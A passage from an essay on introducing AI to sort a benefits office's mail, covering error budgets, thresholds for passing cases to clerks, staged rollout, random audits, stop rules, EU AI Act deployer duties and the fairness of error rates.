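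### A budget for each kind of error

Software reliability engineers use error budgets to decide how much failure to accept. A service that is supposed to work 99.9% of the time is allowed about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Engineers can keep releasing new features until that allowance is used up, and then they stop and work on reliability. Under such a target, the Gmail failure of January 2026 would have used almost seven months' allowance in one morning.

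One minute of downtime is much like another, but wrongly sorted letters differ, so the office sets separate budgets:

- No more than 40 urgent letters may be read too late in 20 working days, slightly fewer than under the clerks.
- No more than 60 routine letters a day may go to the urgent desk, which can handle 160 letters in all. The clerks send it 45.
- A late letter about an eviction within the week has no allowance, and a single case leads to an investigation.

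American food assistance has a limit of this kind. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, explains that state auditors check a random sample of households every month. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of the benefits it pays out. A single combined limit is simple to enforce, but a state could stay below it by reducing overpayments while still underpaying just as many families.

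Some decisions also need more human checking than others. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested software that extracts facts from police crash reports, and calculated what share of its positive findings people would have to review for 90% to be right. Six of the 16 facts needed no review, but people would have to review 72.2% of the findings that a vehicle had been going the wrong way. A single review rate for the whole system would waste effort on some facts and leave too many errors in others.

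### Letting the system decline to decide

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises his rule, which is that the system should pass on a case when the expected loss from deciding is higher than the loss from passing. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and passing has a loss of c, the system should decide only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the probability has to be above 80%.

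The office's two errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a letter is urgent, and r the cost of having a clerk sort it, including the clerk's own mistakes. By the same comparison of expected costs as in the pharmacist's threshold rule, passing is cheaper than either decision when

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

If a clerk's reading costs €1, a needless urgent reading €4 and a missed urgent letter €50, the AI should pass a letter to the clerk when the probability that it is urgent is between 2% and 75%. It should mark letters below that range as routine and letters above it as urgent.

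The rule works only if the probabilities are about right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. In the office's trial, 0.2% of the typed letters that the AI scored below 2% were urgent, which is consistent with their scores. For handwritten letters the share was 3%, so the scores were too low. The office therefore sends all 120 handwritten letters a day to clerks, whatever their score, along with about 45 uncertain typed ones. The last column of the table shows the results.

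A system can also decline to answer some cases without giving accurate probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that works with any score that ranks answers by uncertainty. The method uses test cases with known answers to find the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, with a margin for chance. The guarantee weakens if later cases differ from the test cases. No threshold helps much if the system is equally confident about every case, as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study nearly were.

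### Two equally accurate systems

How well a system flags its doubtful answers can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers with confidence below a threshold went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

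On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

If a system keeps a share k of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the combined reliability is

k × a + (1 − k) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues observed no reviewers and assumed that h was 90%. They estimated a combined reliability of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. By the formula, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it kept and GPT-5.4 on about 78%, so Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

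The exact gap in review is less reliable. Both arrangements did much better than 76%, partly because the researchers added a safety margin and partly because a system with only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues consider it fairer to compare across many targets than at a single one.

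The assumed accuracy of reviewers may matter more. GPT-5.4's arrangement would miss the target if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5's would still meet it if they were right 67.7% of the time. An institution whose reviewers are short of time or tend to agree with the AI has good reason to prefer Sonnet 5's arrangement.

GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, 10.9%, but it did not qualify when tested on new cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, though after allowing for chance, the researchers could be confident only that it was above 72.5%. They recommend repeating the test after any material change to the system, which would include a new version of the model behind the office's software.

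### Starting with a tenth of the mail

The office gives the AI a tenth of the mail for four weeks, then a third, and then all of it. The telephone team's capacity limits the size of the first stage. The team can handle 12 calls a day about missed letters and already receives about six. A tenth of the mail includes about eight urgent letters a day. If the AI missed them all, about six more people would call each day, which the team could just manage. If it missed every urgent letter when handling all the mail, there would be more than 60 calls a day.

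A small first stage also lets clerks reread every letter the AI marks as routine, about 75 a day, before it reaches the pile. But over the four weeks, the office should expect only about three missed letters, too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The first stage is better at exposing gross failures, such as a scanner that drops every second page.

The office moves to the next stage only if it is within every budget and the people who correct errors are keeping up. If it uses up a budget, it stays at its current stage or goes back one until it finds the cause.

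### Auditing letters that nobody questioned

With all the mail, the AI marks about 750 letters a day as routine, more than the clerks can reread. The office audits a random sample instead. If a share p of the letters is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

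The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Finding an error that affects 1% of letters takes a sample of about 300, and finding one that affects 0.1% takes about 3,000. If 300 random letters contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

The sample has to include letters the AI did not flag. If the office checks only those marked urgent or uncertain, it will find many false alarms but miss every urgent letter the AI marked as routine. The auditors may also need information that isn't in the file. In the simulations by Chohlas-Wood, AI can catch a wage that a caseworker mistyped from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. State auditors can find such income because they interview the household again.

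A random sample will contain few members of a small group. If 1% of the letters are in Polish, a sample of 300 will include about three. To find an error that affects 1% of the Polish letters, the office needs a separate sample of 300 of them.

### Stopping the system and hearing complaints

The office audits 50 routine letters a day, or 300 in six days. When the AI is working normally, it misses about 0.2% of them, so one error in 300 is not a concern. The office decides in advance to stop the system if a sample of 300 contains three or more errors. In normal conditions, about 2% of samples would reach that limit by chance. If the AI's miss rate rose to 1%, the office would stop it after the first sample 58% of the time, and at 2%, 94% of the time. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more needless stops.

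To catch a total failure sooner, the office also stops the system if the number of letters marked urgent falls by half in a day, or if more than 12 people call about missed letters.

Someone has to be responsible for acting on these signals. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the problem goes next.

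Stopping the AI doesn't find the letters it has already misfiled. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit with AI agents. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. The pile may hold up to 7,500 letters that the AI marked as routine, and one clerk rereading 250 a day would need 30 days to get through them. If the office has kept every letter's score, clerks can start with the letters that scored closest to the threshold.

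New mail keeps arriving as well, and sorting it by hand takes four people. The office keeps two clerks and trains two caseworkers to help. Every three months, all four sort a full day's mail without the AI. This rehearsal shows whether they are still fast enough and may reveal simpler problems, such as a caseworker who has no access to the old sorting screen.

Complaints need a route that bypasses the AI, because someone whose letter has gone unanswered may write again, and the AI could mark that letter as routine too. The office therefore prints a telephone number and a separate postal address on everything it sends, and the staff who answer complaints read the original letter without seeing the AI's score. A second AI model would be a weaker safeguard, because it might misread the same handwriting.

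### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, but most of them don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the first date as 2 December 2027.

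Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A system that only sorts letters might fall outside it, but the same software would probably be covered if an office later used it to assess claims.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that deployers must suspend a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The table compares these duties with the office's steps.

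| Step | Duty on deployers of high-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Compare the AI with the old process | Not required, though public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Set error budgets, let the AI pass, expand in stages | Not required |
| Have people check the AI | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Audit random samples | Monitor the system and keep logs for at least six months, but no random audit |
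| Fix a stop signal and rehearse the fallback | Suspend use and notify the authorities if a risk appears, but no set signal or rehearsal |
| Offer an independent appeal | Tell people that AI is involved and explain the decision on request, but no independent appeal |

The engineering association VDE notes that the fundamental rights assessment also applies to private providers of public services, and to banks and insurers for some uses. Other laws go further on particular steps, for example the Digital Services Act on complaints and US federal rules on random audits of food assistance.

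A deployer may lack the information it needs to oversee a system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. They found that a company building on another firm's language model may be unable to get the technical details it needs, which leaves the deployer with less information too. A trial alongside staff partly avoids this problem, because the office needs only the AI's answers and can count the errors itself.

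### When people were doing the job badly

One objection is that the procedure holds back useful systems in places where people perform poorly, so each day of testing leaves claimants with a worse service than they could have had. In the Systemic Risk Centre essay, Hsu similarly argues that banks, in hindsight, lost more by adopting digital technology too slowly than they risked by moving too fast.

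Waiting led to an estimated 20 late letters during the trial that the office would have avoided if it had known the best arrangement from the start. But it learned about the handwriting problem from the trial. If it had switched straight to the AI alone, it would have had 22 more late letters in the first 20 days than with the clerks, and would have continued to have more every month until somebody noticed the problem.

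An institution whose reviewers perform poorly should send them fewer cases, or improve the review first. In the READY study's formula, passing cases to people lowers the combined reliability if the AI would have been right on those cases more often than the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which put a ceiling of 90% on every system they tested.

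AI may also help institutions correct errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated a second check of food assistance cases before payment. Choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags that point reviewers to a specific discrepancy. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. The combined method kept its advantage across a wide range of assumptions, but an agency would still have to find out how well the flags work in practice.

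The objection succeeds against a strict version of the proposal, in which an AI system may make only familiar errors. A system whose unfamiliar errors leave 24 letters late is better than clerks whose usual errors leave 44 late, if the delays are no more harmful. Similarity to the old errors is useful because it suggests that existing corrections will work, but once the office has measured how many errors remain after correction, that number matters more than similarity.

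### Errors that nobody complains about

A second objection is that an institution may tolerate an error only because the people it harms have little influence. If the office takes its old error rate as the standard, it also adopts whatever unfairness the old process had.

The office's results support this. The new arrangement cuts late letters from 44 to 24, but only people who type benefit. Late handwritten letters stay at 16, so their share of the total rises from 36% to 67%. Even under the clerks, about 5% of urgent handwritten letters were late, compared with under 2% of typed ones. The overall budget of 40 hides this disparity because the office could meet it without helping anyone who writes by hand.

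The American food assistance limit has similar gaps. In 2024, auditors counted a payment as wrong only if it was off by more than $56, so a family that received $50 too little did not appear in the error rate. They sampled only households that received benefits, which left out those the state had wrongly refused. An agency can also reduce its errors by helping fewer people, and Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the new costs.

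The benefits office can answer part of the objection by setting a separate budget of eight late handwritten letters. The AI has freed most of the clerks' time, and they could use some of it to read handwritten mail a second time. Before it sets any budget, the office should also ask claimants and their advisers which delays do the most harm, since its complaint records mostly reflect people who complain.

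Checking for unequal errors can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. The EU's July regulation allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards. This gives some institutions a legal way to find groups missing from their complaint records.

Sometimes an institution should use AI for a different task because a better budget isn't enough. Saxena and colleagues compare two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, both trained on similar public records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment. Poor and minority families are overrepresented in its data, and a mistake can contribute to separating a family or leave a child in danger. The county's later Hello Baby programme uses predictions to offer support to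 families with newborns. A family it selects by mistake can decline, and one it overlooks can still use the services available to everyone.
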